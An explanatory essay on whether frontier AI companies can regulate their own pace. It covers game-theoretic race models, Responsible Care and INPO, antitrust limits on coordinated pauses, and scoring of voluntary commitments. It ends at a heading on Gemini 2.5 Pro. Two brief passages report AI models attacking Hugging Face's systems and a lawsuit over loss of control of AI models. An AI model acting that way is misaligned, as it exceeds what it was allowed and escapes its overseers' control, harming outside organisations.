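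Amodei accepts the first premise. In June he said that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. In November he said that one reason to reject a pause was the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US cannot just stop while China continues, but doubts that any lead would be decisive, because a country might lead in only some abilities, by a small margin, for a few months, and because military power also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary from September 2026, Alberto argues that a slower pace would not endanger the Western lead, because two American companies dominate the frontier and China is too far behind.

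The argument about competition with China also applies to any slowdown by American companies, because a Chinese developer would catch up just as fast whether they slowed down by law or by choice. It therefore supports leaving the pace to companies only if they would choose to go fast, and it counts equally against campaigners who ask them to hold back voluntarily.

Defenders can reply that a voluntary slowdown is easier to reverse than a legally required one. If a Chinese model came close, companies could speed up at once, while Congress might need months to repeal a law. Legislators could reduce this problem by giving the law an expiry date or a clause that suspends the limit when the lead shrinks, though the clause would work only if someone could measure the lead. Amodei would combine slower development with continued controls on chip exports to China, which are meant to keep China from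 catching up.

### The race to the top

Amodei also makes a more hopeful case for voluntary action, in which competition makes companies safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When one company adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose that company because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies want the same people, so they copy the practice. He says that once a few candidates have told them, rivals become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and companies can also copy any safety technique that a competitor publishes.

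The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own recollection, and he calls the practice only "X". Embedded evaluators fit the pattern, since OpenAI agreed to them soon after Anthropic did. Outsiders can see whether a company has evaluators, and hosting them costs little compared with training a model. A slower pace is harder to spread this way because customers seldom reward a company for a weaker model, and a rival that copied the delay could lose sales. Amodei does not rely on the race to the top to control speed, and his November principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

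A company trying to start a race to the top has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but, as Amodei concedes, "being ahead also accelerates the field". A safety-minded leader may persuade its competitors to adopt better tests while giving them less time to run them. Amodei answers that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

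Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Settling the matter would require knowing how fast and how careful the other companies would have been if Anthropic had never existed. Nobody can observe that, but game theorists can model when a company would hold back while its rivals raced ahead.

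### Who gave the companies the right to decide?

One could object that decisions about safety and pace aren't the companies' to make, even if they know the most and adapt the fastest. An engineered disease or an attack on a power grid would harm people who never bought an AI product and have no vote on any company's board.

Rost turns this objection into tests drawn from political theory. A legitimate arrangement gives the people it affects reasons they could reasonably accept. It meets the test of "non-domination" if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. Rost rated six ways of governing AI on these and four other tests. The developers' voluntary commitments received the lowest rating, "failing", for legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience. The FDA's regime for medical AI was rated "adequate" or "strong" on every test except resilience, and the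 EU AI Act fell in between.

These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost says others could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. Rost also describes companies as reporting on themselves without outside verification. That is less true of Anthropic and OpenAI since they agreed to admit outside evaluators, but both companies can still withdraw that access. Karpf quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

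Defenders can answer that elected legislatures can step in at any time. If Congress considers a rule and rejects it, a company that acts without the rule is respecting a democratic decision. They can add that state control has its own dangers. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", because a government could use it for surveillance or to seize power.

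The appeal to legislatures is a fair answer to Americans, at least if companies tell lawmakers enough about the risks. It is a weaker answer to someone in Brazil or Kenya, who would share the danger but can't vote in American elections. The fear of state power is a reason to check both governments and companies, as Amodei proposes, which goes beyond self-regulation.

### Responsible Care: self-regulation without penalties

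Other dangerous industries have tried to police themselves. The American chemical industry launched its programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a disaster at one firm damaged the reputation of them all. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

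Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had not yet done so.

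King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a method that could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that membership had not helped. The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a company could truthfully advertise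 its progress even if the programme had contributed nothing.

Later research found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the kind of firm that chooses to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants each year, or 69%, though a second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

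One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, self-regulation by AI companies may work better against dangers that would visibly hurt the companies, such as model theft, than against hard-to-trace harms to strangers.

Outside inspection did not clearly reduce accidents further. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents on average.

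### INPO: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the American nuclear industry. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. When the National Commission described the system around 2010, INPO inspected all 66 US nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO paid its own staff salaries comparable to the industry's, which is one way to address the shortage of experts.

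INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president showed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in private, and an executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charged more for plants with poor grades, and a utility that left INPO risked losing its cover.

INPO also reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. In the 1980s its inspectors found employees asleep on the job at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

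According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures came from INPO's own president, James Ellis. There was no group of American plants outside INPO for comparison, so some of the improvement may be due to the NRC or better equipment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the scheme unusually effective, but also describes federal regulators as an important check on the industry.

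### Which conditions hold for AI?

King and Lenox suggest that INPO may have succeeded because the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", able to punish companies that only pretended to take part. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, emphasises other differences: a single shared crisis, regional utilities that competed less, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect.

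| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, in theory | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, shutdown | None in most pledges; fines under some laws |
| Regulator behind the scheme | None that enforced the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant | The EU's AI Office; state authorities with small fines; no general federal power to block releases |
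| Inspection | Companies graded themselves | Experts and peers, every two years | Invited evaluators at some companies; compulsory audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
| Competition | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited | Intense |
| Technical secrets | Some | Few | Many |

AI companies face some of the sanctions and part of the regulatory oversight, mainly in Europe. It is harder to judge whether they share a reputation. A serious AI accident could turn the public against every developer, as Three Mile Island turned it against the nuclear industry. But so far people have also blamed companies individually. California's lawsuit over the loss of control of AI models, for example, was against OpenAI.

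The race to the top depends on recruits and customers rewarding the safer company, which they can do only if they can tell it apart from its rivals. INPO's members cooperated for nearly the opposite reason, because the public would punish all of them for one company's accident. A collective scheme can also make companies harder to tell apart. King and Lenox warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen" for poor performers. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after the chemical industry formed its self-regulatory body, an accident at one firm did less harm to the others. This helped the members but also weakened one of their reasons to monitor each other.

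Competition is the clearest difference. A utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers, but a frontier developer that explained its training methods to a rival's inspectors would give away part of what it sells. The nuclear record therefore supports industry-run inspection backed by a strong regulator, but it is weaker evidence that rivals in a fast-moving market could agree on a pace.

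Even INPO has trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says that start-ups have not seen the benefits of membership and are more likely to regard it as red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's own strong safety culture.

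## Can a company hold back while its rivals do not?

A company that slows down loses sales and some of its lead, while the lower risk benefits everyone, including rivals that kept going. Some chief executives say they would rather slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and asks why coordination is so hard.

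### Two companies, two games

Suppose two developers each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build their next model carefully or fast. The table gives one developer's payoffs, which include everything it cares about, from profit to its own survival. The other developer's payoffs are the same.

| What the companies do | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 3 |
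| It is careful, the rival goes fast | 0 | 0 |
| It goes fast, the rival is careful | 4 | 2 |
| Both go fast | 1 | 1 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. A company that goes fast gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. Both companies therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Trust does not help, because a company gains by going fast even when it is certain that its rival will be careful.

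Now suppose that a company faces a penalty for going fast, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of staff who object. Going fast is worth exactly 1 more than being careful, whatever the rival does, so a penalty of 0.9 changes neither company's choice, while a penalty of 1.1 makes both careful. If a legislature halves a fine that is large enough to work, the fine may therefore have no effect at all. The fines in the American state laws are probably too small to change a large developer's choice.

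In the second game, a company that rushes while its rival is careful gets only 2, because rushing endangers it too. A company now does best by being careful if its rival is careful, but it should still rush if its rival does, so its choice depends on what it expects. If the rival is careful with probability p, a careful company gets 3p on average, and one that rushes gets 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Being careful is better whenever p is more than 1/2.

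A penalty c for going fast, with c below 1, lowers that threshold to (1 − c)/2. With a penalty of 0.4, a company needs to be only 30% sure that its rival will slow down. Modest fines and public criticism can therefore matter in the second game even if they would achieve nothing in the first. Verification also helps, because an inspector's report that the rival has slowed down raises p.

Campaigners often press one company at a time. If their pressure lowers that company's payoff from going fast by more than 1, it will be careful in either game. In the first game, the rival then goes fast and gets 4, while the careful company gets 0. In the second, a rival that can see the change does best by being careful too, and both get 3.

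A binding conditional promise can solve even the first game. Suppose the companies can sign a contract that requires both to be careful and takes effect only once both have signed. A company that signs loses nothing if its rival refuses, and if the rival signs too, both get 3 instead of 1. Each would still gain 1 by cheating in secret, so the contract needs inspections and a penalty above 1.

In both games, companies would rather all be careful than all rush, so Hassabis's and Amodei's answers do not show which game they think they are in. The difference is that a company in the first game would speed up even after its rivals had verifiably stopped. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause in that situation, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. That fits the second game, but a company in the first game would also have reason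 to say it, because it gains if its rivals stop.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the same calculation for any set of payoffs. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rival, if the payoff is high when both are careful and low when both rush, and if it has little to gain by exploiting a careful rival and little to lose by being careful alone. Policymakers could do more to reduce the loss from being careful alone. If safety-minded customers or government contracts raise the lone careful company's payoff from 0 to 0.5, the threshold in the second game falls from 1/2 to 1/3 without any penalty.

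Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They mostly treat companies as caring only about profit, which they consider a worst case. They also think their single-round game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheats. But the game also makes it look too easy to tell whether a company is being careful, since a real company can spend a little less on safety without clearly breaking any agreement.

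### The level of risk decides which game it is

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a race in which a company that always cuts corners has some chance of a disaster that costs it everything. Two safe companies get 59 each, while a safe company facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. Without disasters, two unsafe companies would get 68 each, and an unsafe company facing a safe one would get 121.6, but the risk of disaster lowers both figures.

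At a 30% risk, cutting corners alone is worth about 85 to a company, more than the 59 it gets if both choose safety, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 60% risk, cutting corners alone is worth only about 49. The companies are then in the second game, though each would have to be about 68% sure that the other will choose safety before doing so itself. The switch between the two games comes at a risk of 51.5%. Above 92.1%, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does.

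Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where two companies can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company would gain by slowing down at some point.

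A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, while safety research moves at a share g of the maximum speed of development. Joint pacing becomes possible once the hazard of racing reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above (1 − g)α. The range between these thresholds is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows when each company's progress does more harm to its rival's profit. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

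In one example from the intermediate zone, a leader that slows down alone earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races like its rival. The loss is only 1.5%, but a company that maximises profit would still race. Above the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because the danger it avoids outweighs the lead it loses.

These thresholds come from invented markets, so they can't be used to determine how much risk is too much for a real company. They suggest that the more a company believes its own haste could ruin it, the less reason it has to wait for its rivals to slow down first. Fear of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone does not necessarily have the same effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt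 all players equally. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision because it is the same whoever causes it. An executive can therefore sincerely fear a catastrophe and still race, if convinced that a rival would cause it anyway.

### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that some kinds of information make a race more dangerous, which complicates the case for inspections as a remedy for mistrust. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI works without a disaster equals its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

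If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With two teams (n = 2), μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, safety is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. But if enmity stays at 1 and every team learns everyone's skill, the chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

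Teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. When companies can react, secrecy becomes the problem. In an extension of their pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a company's progress only when it deploys a model, after a lag L. The company can race unseen during that lag and build a lead of L(1 − g). Pacing fails at low risk whatever the lag, but it can survive at intermediate risk if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the lag.

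Faster detection can backfire, though. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can never restart once they stop. Each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If trust is moderate, small improvements in monitoring can make waiting more attractive and eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, but large improvements restore it. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

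Together these results support using evaluators who report quickly on whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. The evaluators do not have to tell its rivals exactly how capable its AI systems are, the kind of knowledge that caused trouble in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### When pledges are enough

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares sanctions on every unsafe company with sanctions only on those that break a pledge. In the model, safe development costs more and takes longer, but a company that wins by developing unsafely may lose everything. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

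If cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the companies as a group do better by cutting corners when the risk of disaster is below 33%. When the risk is above 78%, they learn to be safe without outside pressure. Between those figures, they would all be better off being safe, but they drift towards cutting corners.

Punishing every unsafe company can help in the middle range of risk, but at low risk it also discourages risks that pay off on average. Han and colleagues therefore let companies choose whether to pledge safety. The pledge applies only if both companies make it. If one then cheats, the other company or an outside institution slows it down, while a company that openly refuses to pledge goes unpunished. Refusing gains a company little in the middle range, because a rival that was willing to pledge then cuts corners too. This arrangement produced the best outcome for the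 companies at nearly every level of risk, but when the punishment was inefficient, some companies pledged and then cheated.

A disaster in this model harms only the company that took the gamble, so taking even a 30% chance of ruin can count as worthwhile innovation. If disasters also harmed the public, cutting corners would be acceptable in a narrower range of cases, and the case for punishing companies that refuse to pledge would be stronger.

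The other models also give pledges a limited role. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and agreeing on common aims, which in their model would reduce enmity, and they suggest safety agreements for particularly dangerous races. Askell and colleagues think companies can do much through self-regulation, but they credit regulation and liability with preventing a race to the bottom in industries such as pharmaceuticals. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, companies at intermediate risk can enforce a pledge themselves, because each knows that cheating would restart the race. At low risk no pledge holds, and only an outside penalty could slow the companies. Risk here means risk to the companies themselves, so a danger that barely threatens a developer but could kill many other people calls for an outside penalty.

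### Does another company simply take its place?

A common argument against lone restraint is that if one company stops, another will replace it. According to Felstead, Anthropic has written that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is", and that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Semafor reported that when the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause, one of its executives pointed to competitors "blazing ahead". Competition among developers makes the argument plausible. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that one overtakes another on some benchmark every week.

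How long a company can delay more powerful AI by stopping depends on its lead. If a developer is four months ahead and stops for good while its rivals continue at the same speed, the most advanced AI in the world stops improving for four months and then improves as before. If the developer paused for only two months, the delay would be two months and it would still be in front. A developer in the middle of the pack would cause no direct delay by stopping. If companies really overtake each other every week, most leads are short, so a pause by the leader would usually cause only a short delay.

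But rivals may not continue at the same speed. They could go faster by hiring the company's engineers and winning its customers, but they would also have one less competitor to fear. In *Racing to Ruin*, once the danger is great enough, a company that sees its only active rival stop will stop immediately, because it no longer needs to race to protect its position. Fudenberg and Koh add that the reasoning extends to more than two companies. It requires each company to see the others stop and trust them to act rationally, but the replacement argument also assumes that rivals will race just as hard when they have fewer competitors.

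A departure also changes the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ and e both at 1 and no information about skill, going from five teams to four reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 75%. If a new company enters, the benefit disappears. All teams in the model are equally inclined to be careful, but the company most likely to leave for safety reasons may be the most careful one, and its departure could make the remaining group more dangerous on average. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, makes a related distinction between a front-runner, which may pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

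A company that holds back alone can affect the industry's norms even if it doesn't delay AI development. Askell and colleagues describe trust as self-reinforcing because a company that visibly trusts its rivals gives them a reason to trust it in return. This can be enough to make the rivals careful in the second game, but in the first it only shows them that careful companies lose. A company that leaves the industry permanently can no longer set an example, so a temporary halt may do more for norms than a permanent one.

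Supporters of restraint can also argue that some dangers are specific to one company. If a company withholds a model that tends to break into other companies' systems, a rival's next release does not bring back that particular flaw. OpenAI has stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. That pause was a temporary response to a specific failure, so it does not show whether a company could withstand a year behind its rivals.

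### Why competition law gets in the way

A binding agreement with inspections and penalties would solve both games, but it might be illegal in the United States. Hua and Belfield (2021) warned in *AI & Antitrust* of a tension between cooperation on safe AI and laws that protect competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, such as deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead, an AI policy researcher, points out that a joint pause takes the form of a deal to stop developing and releasing products.

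Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers cannot rely on that. A company that lost could owe triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

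The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, which would then pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a high risk if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would fall in between. The notifications and penalties that would make a promise credible to rivals would also help to prove in court that the companies had an agreement. The legal risk of a public promise to slow down if others do is hard to judge, because the promise is one company's statement until the others accept it.

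In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Altman had said in July that any slowdown must not "feel like collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

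Companies have more freedom to discuss safety than to agree on speed. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one just to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberthreats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for sharing details of technical threats and vulnerabilities, but says it may not settle whether rivals can coordinate their pace or release dates. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly, even about security.

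Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. The payoffs in the two games support his concern, because companies that fix prices also do better by cooperating, while their customers pay more. A regulator therefore has to ask whether a joint slowdown would benefit the public or only the companies.

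The government could start by issuing guidelines that describe the kinds of pause the agencies would judge under the rule of reason. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the American Action Forum reports that they have asked for comments on a replacement. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells it in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The department relaunched these letters on July 8, 2026, but four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter gives a company some assurance, but the department can change its mind and private plaintiffs can still sue.

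Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Holland & Knight considers the protection from existing statutes, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partial.

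Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law could also impose the penalty missing from the first game, and a company would no longer have to trust its rivals to be careful. But it would bind only developers within its jurisdiction, and Felstead sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

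## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

People who judge whether a company is being careful mostly have to rely on what it publishes about itself, whereas game theorists can assume that everyone knows. The longest records cover the promises companies made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

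- have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming");
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect their model weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy a model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- label AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
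- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it.

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the September commitments covered only models more powerful than each company's own best model. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The team did not use leaks or press reports.

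Wang and colleagues found that companies scored 52% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The seven companies that signed first, in July, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. The later group still had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so lack of time probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. Inflection was in the first group but scored only 37%.

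### From a promise to a score

Salesforce had promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses in its AI systems, or to include those systems in an existing bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security flaws. To score this commitment, Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. For the first, they looked for a scheme that was open to outsiders and covered the company's main AI model or system. For the second, they looked for evidence that the company had extended an existing programme to AI.

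Salesforce described its bug bounty programme as a defence against AI-powered attacks, but did not say that it would pay people to find flaws in Salesforce's own AI. Salesforce therefore scored zero out of two, although it had said that it kept its promise.

This scoring is too strict, because the promise let companies choose between two options. Google, Meta and three others took only one, which was enough to keep the promise, but they got half marks. The average score for this commitment was 34%, although eight of the 16 companies had taken at least one option.

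### How much do the scores mean?

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. On the other commitments, a company that kept its promise privately scored the same as one that ignored it. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Actual security could therefore be much better than the 17% score suggests. That risk only partly excuses companies for not disclosing more, though, because each of the three security practices that Wang and colleagues looked for had been disclosed by at least one company.

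Other points were easy to earn. The companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying how, so Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Companies whose main models produced no audio or images got all four points for labelling such content. Without those four indicators, Salesforce's total would fall from 50% to 42%.

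A company may also have kept a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to advertise them. Wang and colleagues did not compare companies' conduct before and after signing, so even a perfect score would not show that a commitment had changed what a company did. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done differently because of it.

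These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but a different method produced a similar pattern. A journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

### The Seoul commitments

The promise that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised to give reasons for later changes and to explain how, if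 at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. They could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details if the harm from publishing them would outweigh the benefit to society.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The other six (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai) had published nothing. Ten of the original 16 had kept their promise, at least formally.

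Some of the 12 were late. An earlier version of METR's list, from about March 2025, showed no framework for Nvidia and only a draft for xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published theirs by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies supply a framework to the AI Office, but in Seoul it promised to publish its framework.

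The frameworks leave a lot out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all 12 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

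No company committed to a process for discovering unanticipated kinds of risk. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks did not make clear who had the final say over decisions such as halting development.

A company can score low here without breaking a promise, because the companies never agreed in Seoul to match the nuclear industry. They did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition, which makes such an assessment very difficult. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, despite promising to explain changes.

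A company can publish a framework without putting it into practice. The Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, though for Anthropic it relied on the company's own account. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after the summit.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

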